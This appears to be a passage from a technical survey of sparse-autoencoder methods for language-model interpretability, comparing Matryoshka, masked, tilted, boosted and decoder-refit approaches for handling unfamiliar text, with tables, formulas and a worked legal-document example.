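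Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups and 500 million training tokens from the Pile. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. Explained variance was 70% rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAE's performance on most tests improved or stayed stable, while other designs often got worse.

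Of the paper's tests, spurious correlation removal is the closest to a distribution shift. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender are correlated, then remove the latents that represent gender and check whether the classifier still identifies professions. Matryoshka SAEs did much better than the alternatives. However, this tests a change in how profession and gender are related, not text that is new to the SAE. Bussmann and colleagues don't report whether reconstruction or probe performance drops less with Matryoshka SAEs on unfamiliar text.

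The reduction in absorption may also be limited to common concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the improvement concerns first letters, and that tests on board games, where researchers know the true concepts, do not distinguish Matryoshka SAEs from other designs. First letters are relevant to a large share of tokens, so their latents are likely to be in an early group. A general concept that is rare in the training text, such as a harmful request, may not get a latent until the last group, which adds more than half of the dictionary in the Gemma experiment. If the latents for its specific cases are also in that group, no smaller group penalises them for absorbing the general concept.

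Another open question is how reproducible the latents are. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nested loss does not guarantee that the same useful latents appear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

### Token masking

*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses token masking, which changes the text instead of the loss. A random 30% of tokens are replaced with "..." before the text enters the language model, and the SAE learns to reconstruct the resulting activations. Masking also affects the activations at the remaining tokens, because those activations depend on context. The aim is to make concepts occur together less regularly, so that the training objective rewards the SAE less for combining them in one latent.

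It isn't obvious why masking should help with "starts with S" and "short", which come from the same word, because masking that word removes both concepts and masking its neighbours removes neither. Masking seems better suited to associations between different words, such as a topic and its usual phrasing. It may also help more generally by giving the SAE more varied activations to train on.

The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 500 million tokens of web text, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All were Matryoshka SAEs, so the results show what masking adds to nested training. The table gives some results at an L0 of 20. Higher is better on every measure, including the absorption score.

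| Measure | Pythia, no masking | Pythia, masking | Gemma, no masking | Gemma, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| Explained variance | 72.2 | 71.3 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
| Probes on a few latents | 73.5 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 19.8 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 21.2 |

Masking more tokens reduced absorption further but made reconstruction worse. On Pythia, masking half of the tokens raised the absorption score to 89.6 and lowered explained variance to 69.5%.

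Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested transfer to new domains on the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. Masking raised the average AUC by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, again at an L0 of 20. Probes on raw activations still did better for both models. This is direct evidence that a training objective can improve transfer, but the gains are small. The comparison also seems to rely on one SAE per setting, so it is hard to know how much of the gain could come from a different random start.

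The paper describes the improvement on its standard measures as consistent, but its tables show mixed results. Across five measures, four values of L0 and two models, masking did worse in 16 of 40 comparisons, including half of those on Gemma. Many of these losses are under one point, but some are larger, such as a fall from 17.6 to 16.0 on Gemma at an L0 of 160 in a test of whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. Masking also produced large gains, such as a rise from 23.0 to 30.1 in spurious correlation removal on Gemma at an L0 of 40.

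Narayanaswamy and colleagues report results in new domains only at an L0 of 20, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that an L0 near 200 is best for BatchTopK SAEs at the same layer of Gemma. Absorption is worst at low L0, so masking can help most there. On Pythia, doubling L0 from 20 to 40 without masking raised the absorption score to 91.6, a larger improvement than masking gave at an L0 of 20. Doubling L0 also improved reconstruction, though more latents are then active per input. Masking might therefore add little for someone who can use a higher L0.

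These tests measure whether probes still work after changes such as translation or altered names, but not reconstruction error on long documents, jailbreaks or misspelt text. Training on broken contexts could plausibly help with damaged text, and repeating the typo experiments with a masked and an unmasked SAE would be an easy way to check.

### Tilted risk and Specialized SAEs

Absorption hides cases of a concept that already has a latent, whereas a rare concept may have no latent at all. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, propose two remedies, which they call Specialized SAEs and tilted empirical risk minimisation. A Specialized SAE is a general SAE that developers train further on text selected for one subject. Tilted training gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it minimises

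$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $t$ is the tilt. Each example's share of the training signal is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, this gives:

| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight of the loss of 1 | Weight of the loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.43 | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 2.86 | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

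At a tilt near zero, the result is the ordinary average of the two losses. As the tilt grows, it approaches the larger loss, and the other example has almost no influence. Muhamed and colleagues use tilts of 500 and a billion. At a billion, training depends almost entirely on the example with the highest loss in each batch.

They first tried this with an SAE of 64 latents on a very small language model trained on simple stories. A tilt of a billion reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. High loss can come from rare concepts, but also from corrupted text or from tokens with extremely large activations, such as the start token. A strong tilt would direct training towards those as well.

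For the main experiments, they started from a public SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. To specialise it in physics, they took about 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a seed and searched OpenWebText for similar text, selecting 13.9 million tokens. They compared several ways of searching:

- BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, with more weight on rare words.
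- Dense retrieval converts the documents and the seed into vectors with a separate model and picks the documents with the most similar vectors.
- TracIn reranks the documents found by either method, preferring those whose effect on the SAE's weights would be most like the seed's.

Muhamed and colleagues tested the resulting SAEs on physics papers and, for an out-of-distribution test, on physics questions written as instructions. Dense retrieval preserved the model's predictions better than BM25 on both datasets at the same L0. BM25 did reasonably well on the papers but poorly on the instructions. Similarly, training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions. They suggest that this SAE fitted both the subject and the format of the papers.

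This is useful evidence about choosing training text for a shift in format, but it doesn't test the tilt. On the physics papers, tilted SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as untilted ones when L0 was between 85 and 100, and had larger errors outside this range. They were trained on text from web pages, so even this test involves some shift, and the tilt brought no clear gain in fidelity. According to the paper, methods that minimise the worst loss are known to improve robustness to unfamiliar data, but this claim is based on other kinds of models.

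The results on rare concepts are more favourable. The researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent's direction makes most likely as the model's next token, and counted a token as covered if it appeared on any list. The SAE trained with dense retrieval covered many more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the one trained further on all of OpenWebText. Adding a tilt shifted the distribution of coverage further towards rare tokens, but the researchers scaled every SAE's total coverage to one for this comparison, so it does not show whether the tilted SAE covers more rare tokens in total. Explanations of the tilted SAE's latents were also better than the baseline's at predicting which new passages would activate the latents. Without the tilt, the specialised SAE's explanations were no better than the baseline's.

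The paper's most cited figure comes from Specialized SAEs trained without the tilted objective. The researchers used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile, then fine-tuned SAEs for Pythia-70M on this text. They removed gender latents from a classifier that had seen only male professors and female nurses. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% using the general SAEs. After they retrained the classifier's final layer, the gap shrank to half a point (89.5% and 89.0%). As with Matryoshka SAEs, the distribution shift is between the classifier's training and test data, and the specialized SAEs had trained on text chosen to resemble the biographies.

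The retrieval method needs only a handful of examples, so it is practical for auditors who know roughly what they are looking for. However, a seed of familiar jailbreaks will mostly retrieve similar text. Tilted training doesn't need a seed, so it could in principle help with concepts nobody thought to include, but it can only emphasise examples that appear in the training text. It also needs more computation and can be numerically unstable at high tilts.

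### End-to-end fine-tuning and Aligned Training

Two other methods improve fidelity on standard benchmarks, but there is little evidence about how well they work on unfamiliar inputs. End-to-end training adds a loss term that measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that using this term for only the last 25 million training tokens reduced delta loss by 20% to 50%. Tests of the latents themselves gave mixed results. SAEs trained end to end from the start had more absorption than ordinary ones, despite similar delta loss, so preserving the model's predictions doesn't ensure that general latents are reliable.

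Karvonen trained on the Pile and didn't test whether the lower delta loss carries over to a different kind of text. A very small correction to the SAE's weights produced more than half of the improvement, which suggests that much of the error has a simple common cause. Such a correction might transfer well if the same error occurs on all text, but it wouldn't help with a concept missing from the dictionary.

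Instead of adding a term to the loss, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction to equal one. In ordinary SAEs this product is near zero for many latents, so the encoder barely detects the direction that the decoder adds. The constraint reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero in small ReLU SAEs, and it made dictionaries from different random starts more similar. More live latents could improve coverage of rare concepts, though the paper doesn't test this.

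The SAEs were trained on the Pile and evaluated on OpenWebText, so the improvement in fidelity held on a separate dataset. The shift is mild at most, because the Pile also contains a lot of web text. The result also doesn't show whether the constraint reduces the effect of the shift, since an SAE that is better on the Pile would probably be better on OpenWebText too. On spurious correlation removal, Brzozowski and Chung found an improvement at every L0 for Pythia-160M. For Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, a range that includes many of the public SAEs people use.

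## Adapting a trained autoencoder to new inputs

Masked, nested and tilted training all need a new training run. Many users already have a trained SAE, often with labels for its latents, and want to apply it to a new kind of text. They can train all its weights further (fine-tuning), add latents and leave the old ones unchanged (boosting), or change only the decoder.

These options affect labels differently because a label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. Replacing only the decoder doesn't change which latents are active on an input, but it can change what each one contributes to the reconstruction.

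| What changes | When old latents are active | Fidelity on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Almost the same after a few million tokens, probably very different after a billion | Can fall sharply |
| Added latents only | The same | Almost the same if the new latents have enough training data |
| Decoder only | The same | Untested, but users can keep the old decoder for the original text |

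### Fine-tuning all the weights

Fine-tuning continues the original training on new activations. Kissane and colleagues needed only 5 million tokens to adapt their Mistral SAE to the chat model. They kept the original loss, learning rate and L1 coefficient, and reduced the batch size from 4,096 to 256. This was their first attempt, with no hyperparameter tuning. For Qwen1.5 0.5B, 2.5 million tokens reduced the fraction of variance unexplained from 2.6 to 0.26, against 0.24 for an SAE trained from scratch. The initial value was so high because of a few tokens with extremely large activations. They did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as new ones. They kept the text the same, so the SAEs were adapted to a new model but not to new text.

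The forum post *Domain specific SAEs* fine-tunes a general SAE for Gemma 2B on textbooks in a single subject, such as high-school biology or college maths, with 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. Fine-tuning removed part of the prediction loss that the general SAE had added. The encoder hardly changed, and the latents were active on web text as often as before and on the same examples. The old labels therefore still applied, but the SAE had gained no recognisable physics or biology latents. The improvement seems to have come from small changes to many decoder directions.

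Longer fine-tuning has a much larger effect. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an SAE for Qwen2.5 7B on a billion tokens of United Nations debates. Its explained variance (one minus FVU) rose from 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general web text, where L0 rose from 50 to 81. Because so many more latents are active on web text, many of the old labels are probably wrong. Fine-tuning still gave the best result on the debates, so it could be a reasonable choice for someone who will never use the SAE on web text again and has no labels to keep.

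### SAEBoost

Koriagin and colleagues want to add knowledge of a domain without this damage. Their method, SAEBoost, freezes the existing SAE and trains a second, smaller one to predict its errors on the new text:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W'_{dec}\,\sigma(W'_{enc}\,x + b'_{enc}), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second SAE, or booster, takes the activation $x$ as input but learns to output the error $e$. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. The booster has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction when all its latents are inactive.

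Each booster had 1,024 latents and was trained on a billion tokens from one domain, with an average of five latents active per token during training. The researchers tested the boosters on their own Qwen SAE, trained on FineWeb-Edu, and on a public Llama Scope SAE.

| Text | Base SAE | Explained variance before | After | L0 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 | 0.716 | 47 | 52 |
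| Chemistry | Llama Scope | 0.551 | 0.702 | 52 | 57 |
| Russian web text | Qwen | 0.455 | 0.725 | 57 | 62 |
| Russian web text | Llama Scope | 0.657 | 0.713 | 54 | 59 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 | 0.774 | 56 | 61 |
| UN debates | Llama Scope | 0.668 | 0.756 | 55 | 60 |

The boosted SAEs use five more latents per token, but that explains little of the gain. By the GPT-4 scaling formula given earlier, a 10% higher L0 lowers FVU by only about 2%, whereas the booster halved the Qwen SAE's FVU on Russian text. The general SAE therefore probably lacked directions for Russian. The gain was even larger on Japanese, where explained variance rose from 0.35 to 0.70.

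The booster also improved the model's predictions. With the Qwen SAE on Russian text, prediction loss fell from 4.72 to 2.06. Koriagin and colleagues describe these figures as changes in loss, but the same column lists 2.39 for ordinary web text, so they appear to be the model's total loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. If so, the paper's percentage improvements understate how much of the loss added by the SAE the booster removed.

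On general web text, the boosters changed explained variance by less than 1%, because their latents were mostly inactive there. But a booster trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance there by up to 31%, presumably because its latents were active on text where they weren't useful. This reduction became minimal after about 200 million tokens of training.

The researchers also compared boosting with other ways of changing the Qwen SAE. An extended SAE adds 1,024 latents to the dictionary and trains only those. Stitching fine-tunes the whole SAE, then takes the 1,024 latents that changed most and copies them into the original.

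| Method | Explained variance, UN debates | Explained variance, web text | L0, UN debates | L0, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 0.515 | 50 | 81 |
| SAEBoost | 0.774 | 0.719 | 61 | 50 |
| Extended SAE, random start | 0.774 | 0.716 | 64 | 52 |
| Stitching | 0.703 | 0.719 | 57 | 50 |

Boosting has only a small advantage over extending the dictionary. On chemistry and Russian, the extended SAE reconstructed the new text slightly better but used more active latents. Similar results are expected, because both methods minimise the same reconstruction error when the old latents are frozen. The difference presumably comes from the sparsity limit, which old and new latents share in an extended SAE, so new latents can displace old ones.

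Users can also run several boosters at once. With all three active, explained variance on the UN debates was 0.770 instead of 0.774, and on web text it fell to 0.715. Since each booster trains separately on the same base SAE's errors, two of them can learn the same missing concept and add it twice. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* describes training SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the previous ones. That would avoid this duplication, but removing an early booster would disrupt the later ones.

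### What the new latents represent

Training a booster on the old SAE's errors can give a concept a misleading direction. Suppose a legal concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and appears in an activation as (3, 4). If the old SAE reconstructs this as (3, 0), the error is (0, 4), so the booster learns the direction (0, 1). The two reconstructions add up to the original activation, but the new latent represents only the part of the concept that the old SAE missed. Adding this latent's direction to the model's activations to trigger the concept would therefore add an incomplete version of it.

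This also weakens one of the arguments for boosting. Koriagin and colleagues found that booster directions were less similar to the old dictionary than directions from the other methods, and concluded that boosters capture more new information. In the example, the concept's cosine similarity with the old direction (1, 0) is 0.6, but the booster direction's is 0, so some of the apparent novelty may come from subtracting the old reconstruction.

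Examples and automated scores give more direct support. The chemistry booster learned latents for hydrogen chemistry and supramolecular structures. The old latents closest to the hydrogen one included one for "personal relationships". A language model used the latents' labels to identify the passages that activate them, and its average score was 0.75 for booster latents and 0.67 for old ones. But the researchers scored the booster latents on chemistry text and the old ones on web text, which may explain part of the difference.

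*Domain specific SAEs* also trained a small SAE on the general SAE's errors, with far less data. It recovered slightly less prediction loss than fine-tuning did, but its latents activated less often on web text and were less similar to the general SAE's latents. In a blind test, two people rated latents trained on errors as more specific to their subject than latents from a small SAE trained directly on the textbooks. The post covers one model and doesn't measure whether so little training harmed fidelity on general text.

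### The faithfulness gap

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) change only the SAE's decoder. They argue that an SAE fails on new text because the model's activations vary along new directions, while the dictionary still matches the old ones. Their method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), needs about 2,000 activations from the new text and no gradient-based training.

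They describe activations by their second-moment matrix, the average of $x x^\top$ over a text:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x x^\top\,]$$

For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top M u$ is the average squared size of the activations along $u$. The $r$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the $r$ perpendicular directions along which activations are largest. These eigenvectors span the active subspace. If they are the columns of $U$, then $\Pi = U U^\top$ projects any activation onto that subspace.

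The dictionary gets a subspace of the same size from the top $r$ left singular vectors of $W_{dec}$, the directions along which the decoder directions are most concentrated. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the dictionary's projection and the new text's:

$$\Delta(\Pi_{dec}) = \lVert \Pi_{new} - \Pi_{dec} \rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is zero if the subspaces are identical and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

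The first bound says that the active subspace can't move far if the second moments change little:

$$\Delta(\Pi_{old}) \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{old}}\,\lVert M_{new} - M_{old} \rVert_F$$

Here $\gamma_{old}$ is the difference between the $r$-th and $(r+1)$-th eigenvalues of $M_{old}$. If this difference is small, a slight change in the text can replace some of the top $r$ directions.

The second bound concerns projection loss, the average squared error $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \Pi x \rVert^2$ from keeping only the part of an activation inside a subspace. The lowest possible loss for $r$ dimensions is $L(\Pi_{new})$, and the gap limits the excess on both sides:

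$$\frac{\gamma_{new}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{dec}) - L(\Pi_{new}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{new}$. Any gap costs something, provided $\gamma_{new}$ is positive, and the cost grows with its square.

For example, suppose web activations have an average squared size of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and these values are swapped for legal text. With $r = 1$, the gap between the two active subspaces is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the first bound is 2.83. On legal text, keeping only the old axis (the first) loses 9, while keeping only the new one (the second) loses 1. The excess loss is therefore 8, and the second bound holds with equality.

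These results are correct for projection onto a few directions, but an SAE doesn't work that way. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) has (1, 0) as its top direction, so its gap on the legal text is as large as possible. Yet the second latent alone reconstructs a legal activation of (0, 4) exactly. A real dictionary usually spans the whole space, so projecting onto its full span loses nothing.

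Lim and colleagues' measurements raise the same doubt. Their argument assumes that the dictionary's subspace roughly matches the active subspace of its training text. With $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is 11.3, and the gap on training text was 9.8 for a GPT-2 SAE and 10.0 for a Pythia SAE, equivalent to an overlap of only about a quarter. By the paper's measure, better alignment could remove about 99% of the Pythia SAE's projection loss on training text, yet the SAE's actual reconstruction raises prediction loss there by only about 0.02. The assumption holds better for transcoders, related networks that read the input of one of the model's sublayers and reconstruct its output.

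### Rotating and refitting the decoder

GAE first rotates the dictionary into the new active subspace, then adjusts it to fit individual activations:

1. Run the model on the new text, estimate $M_{new}$, and take its top $r$ eigenvectors $U_{new}$.
2. Describe each decoder direction by its $r$ coordinates in the dictionary's own subspace, rotate these coordinates with a matrix $T$, and place the result in the new subspace:

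$$\tilde{W} = U_{new}\,T\,U_{dec}^\top W_{dec}$$

3. Choose the $T$ that keeps $\tilde{W}$ closest to the original decoder. If $U_{dec}^\top W_{dec} W_{dec}^\top U_{new}$ has the singular value decomposition $A \Sigma B^\top$, the answer is $T = B A^\top$.
4. Keep the encoder fixed and find the decoder weights $W$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - W f(x_i) - b \rVert^2 + \lambda_{geom}\lVert (I - \Pi_{new})\,W \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{pres}\lVert W - \tilde{W} \rVert_F^2$$

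The last step is a regression that predicts activations from latent values, with two penalties. One discourages directions outside the new subspace, and the other keeps the decoder near its rotated version. The regression has an exact solution, so it doesn't need iterative training.

The rotation discards everything outside the dictionary's top $r$ dimensions. In the four-latent example, it keeps only the first coordinate of each direction and moves it to the second axis, so the directions become (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0, 0.8), up to sign. This closes the gap completely, but it sets to zero the direction of the latent that had reconstructed the legal activation perfectly. The refit can restore that direction if the latent is active in the sample.

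The formula implies that a latent that is never active in the sample keeps its rotated direction. A sample of 2,048 activations probably leaves most of a large dictionary inactive. In three of the twelve main comparisons, $r$ was 4, which confines all those latents to a four-dimensional subspace. This is a serious drawback for an auditor, because latents for rare behaviour are the least likely to be active in the sample.

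### Comparison with methods that train

Lim and colleagues tested GAE on SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. They used web pages newer than the models' pretraining data, company financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to induce hallucinations. They compared GAE with fine-tuning on 5 million tokens and with three methods that used 100 million tokens each: retraining, SAEBoost, and FaithfulSAE, which retrains on text the model generated. They also compared it with an SAE trained on the original text with a tilted loss.

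Besides delta loss, they report a comprehensiveness score, based on the model's score (logit) for a target token. If $\ell$ is this logit with the full reconstruction, $\ell_{-32}$ the logit after removing the 32 most important latents, and $\ell_{\varnothing}$ the logit after removing all of them, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\ell - \ell_{-32}}{\lvert \ell - \ell_{\varnothing} \rvert}$$

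A third measure averages this ratio over removals of 1 to 128 latents. The tables show comprehensiveness (higher is better), then absolute delta loss (lower is better), for SAEs.

| Comprehensiveness | GPT-2, web | GPT-2, filings | GPT-2, HaluEval | Pythia, web | Pythia, filings | Pythia, HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.796 | 0.667 | 1.134 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |
| Tilted training | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.987 | 1.486 | 1.787 | 1.762 |
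| Fine-tuning | 0.802 | 0.687 | 1.155 | 1.618 | 1.832 | 1.880 |
| Retraining | 0.856 | 0.797 | 1.276 | 1.681 | 1.848 | 1.855 |
| SAEBoost | 0.786 | 0.650 | 1.243 | 1.451 | 1.598 | 1.830 |
| FaithfulSAE | 0.760 | 0.683 | 1.082 | 1.642 | 1.769 | 1.678 |
| GAE | 0.871 | 0.809 | 1.303 | 1.677 | 1.946 | 1.885 |

| Absolute delta loss | GPT-2, web | GPT-2, filings | GPT-2, HaluEval | Pythia, web | Pythia, filings | Pythia, HaluEval |
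|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.0185 | 0.0089 | 0.0406 | 0.0216 | 0.0170 | 0.0252 |
| Tilted training | 0.0183 | 0.0145 | 0.0401 | 0.0237 | 0.0167 | 0.0292 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0015 | 0.0068 | 0.0218 | 0.0216 | 0.0131 | 0.0174 |
| Retraining | 0.0375 | 0.0065 | 0.0300 | 0.0563 | 0.0261 | 0.0209 |
| SAEBoost | 0.0120 | 0.0098 | 0.0448 | 0.0211 | 0.0152 | 0.0166 |
| FaithfulSAE | 0.0262 | 0.0074 | 0.0278 | 0.0307 | 0.0205 | 0.0514 |
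| GAE | 0.0011 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 | 0.0207 | 0.0098 | 0.0163 |

Across SAEs, transcoders and all three measures, GAE was best in 32 of 36 comparisons, tied in one and lost three. All three losses were on Pythia, by very small margins. Retraining had higher comprehensiveness for the SAE on web text and a higher averaged score on filings (0.970 against 0.968). Fine-tuning had lower delta loss for the transcoder on web text (0.0264 against 0.0269).

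These are remarkable results for GAE, which adapts a Pythia decoder in 2.9 seconds, compared with about 12 minutes for fine-tuning and four hours for retraining. But many of the wins are narrow, and each trained baseline comes from a single run. Lim and colleagues also chose GAE's rank and penalties separately for each kind of text, using comprehensiveness and delta loss on held-out samples, and GAE's times don't include this search.

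The delta loss results also look unstable. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, GAE's delta loss was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192. Adding data would not normally make the loss about nine times worse and then bring it back down, so differences of a few thousandths between methods may mean little.

A new decoder can raise comprehensiveness without giving a better explanation, by making the latents' effects on the target logit cancel more. If one latent raises the logit by 5 and another lowers it by 3, removing the first gives a score of 5/2 = 2.5. A single latent that raises the logit by 2 has the same total effect, but removing it gives a score of only 1.

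It's also unclear how much worse the unadapted models performed on new kinds of text. On held-out text from its training corpus, the unadapted Pythia SAE had a comprehensiveness of 1.438 and a delta loss of 0.0246, and its scores on the three new kinds of text were similar or better. GPT-2's transcoder did score clearly lower on HaluEval, dropping from 1.011 to 0.737. GAE also improved comprehensiveness on text from the training corpus, to 1.508 for the Pythia SAE. The researchers attribute this to small differences between samples of the same corpus. A simpler explanation is that refitting and tuning a decoder on text like the test text helps on familiar and unfamiliar text alike.

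On Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE of 131,072 latents, the gains from GAE were small. Comprehensiveness on HaluEval rose from 0.7892 to 0.7936, and delta loss fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Fine-tuning reached 0.7913 and 0.0609 with about 200,000 tokens, compared with 5 million in the other tests. It took almost five and a half hours, while GAE took 30 seconds. But fine-tuning processed only about 10 tokens per second, compared with about 7,000 on Pythia, so the long runtime was probably due more to the setup than to fine-tuning itself.

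### Does closing the gap explain the gains?

If misalignment caused the failures, rotation alone should help. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, Lim and colleagues tested each step separately.

| Decoder | Faithfulness gap | Comprehensiveness | Absolute delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | Not stated |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
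| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the explanation much worse. The refit alone left most of the gap but achieved half the gain in comprehensiveness and about 90% of the reduction in delta loss that the two steps achieved together. Rotating before the refit improved the final result, so the geometry may contribute something, but most of the fidelity gain came from the refit, which is ordinary regression. Other methods that align the geometry without a refit also did badly. Three of them increased delta loss at least sixfold on the Pythia SAE and newer web text.

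The SAE results are harder to explain, because GAE used rotation alone in four of the six SAE comparisons, including all three for GPT-2. The rank for GPT-2 was 512 of 768 dimensions, so the rotation kept most of the dictionary. It's not obvious why rotating the decoder without changing the encoder should reduce GPT-2's delta loss on HaluEval from 0.0406 to 0.0017. In a separate test of different ranks, the lowest delta loss for the same kind of SAE was 0.0049, so the two sets of figures don't quite match.

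A new decoder also can't repair latents that fail to activate. In the first example of an unfamiliar input, the activation (0, −4) activated neither latent, so refitting the decoder could change its reconstruction only through the constant $b$, which is the same for every input. Changing $b$ may be enough if the new text shifts all activations by the same amount, but it can't help with a legal term that appears in some sentences and activates no latents. Of the causes of failure described earlier, refitting can correct errors in directions and, to some extent, in the size of latent values, but it doesn't change the encoder's choice of latents or the sparsity limit.

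Latents' labels may also become inaccurate after adaptation. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the activations the same doesn't guarantee that latents keep their meaning or causal effect. In one GPT-2 example, three latents together favoured unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 before adaptation, and nationalities over unrelated words by 1.39 afterwards. They present this as an improvement, since the model's next word was "American", but it also shows that the same latents, with the same values, can have the opposite total effect under a new decoder.

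They then checked nine latents they had chosen using the original decoder, three each for nationalities, first names and professions. Each latent kept the sign of its effect in 93% to 96% of cases. This is reassuring for clear concepts that occur often in the new text, but it provides no evidence about latents that were inactive in the adaptation sample.

### A worked choice for legal documents

Suppose a lawyer's research team has an SAE with 65,536 labelled latents, trained on English web text in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The team now has 20 million tokens of contracts and court judgments and wants to search them by label while still using the SAE on web pages.

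The team should first check whether it has a problem. The UN debates are probably the closest published test, since they come from a collection of legal text. The Qwen SAE's explained variance on them was 0.693, slightly below the 0.719 on web text. The team should measure FVU, L0 and delta loss on legal and web text, and report the first 1,024 positions separately from later ones. If the results are poor only at later positions, the cause is document length, and training on longer sequences is a better response than adding legal vocabulary.

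If FVU is clearly higher at ordinary positions, a decoder refit is a useful test because it takes seconds. The team could skip the rotation and penalise changes from the original decoder, so that latents absent from the sample keep their directions. They would fit the decoder on some documents and measure the error on others, ideally from different courts or firms.

| Result on held-out legal documents | Reasonable choice |
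|---|---|
| Error close to that on web text | Keep the SAE and check labels on legal examples |
| The refit removes most of the extra error | Use the new decoder for legal text and the old one for web pages |
| Most of the extra error remains | Train a booster |
| The team will only ever study legal text and doesn't need the old labels | Fine-tune all the weights, or train a legal SAE |

If most of the error remains, the team could train a booster, which would leave the 65,536 existing latents and their labels unchanged and add about 1,000 to interpret. The team's 20 million tokens are well below the 100 million that Koriagin and colleagues found necessary to protect general text. The team could add public legal text, of which there are hundreds of gigabytes, or switch the booster off for web pages, so that the original SAE works exactly as before. They would still have to check that a booster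 trained on so little text works on new legal documents.

The booster would not correct an old latent that misses its concept in legal prose. If the latent labelled "limits on liability" does not activate on clauses that begin "in no event shall", the booster may learn a separate latent for those clauses, and the team would need to search with both. To check whether that is enough, they could have a lawyer mark such clauses in a few dozen contracts and count how many the two latents find. They could also train a probe on the raw activations from some of the marked contracts and test it on the rest, which would show whether the model represents the clauses that both latents miss.
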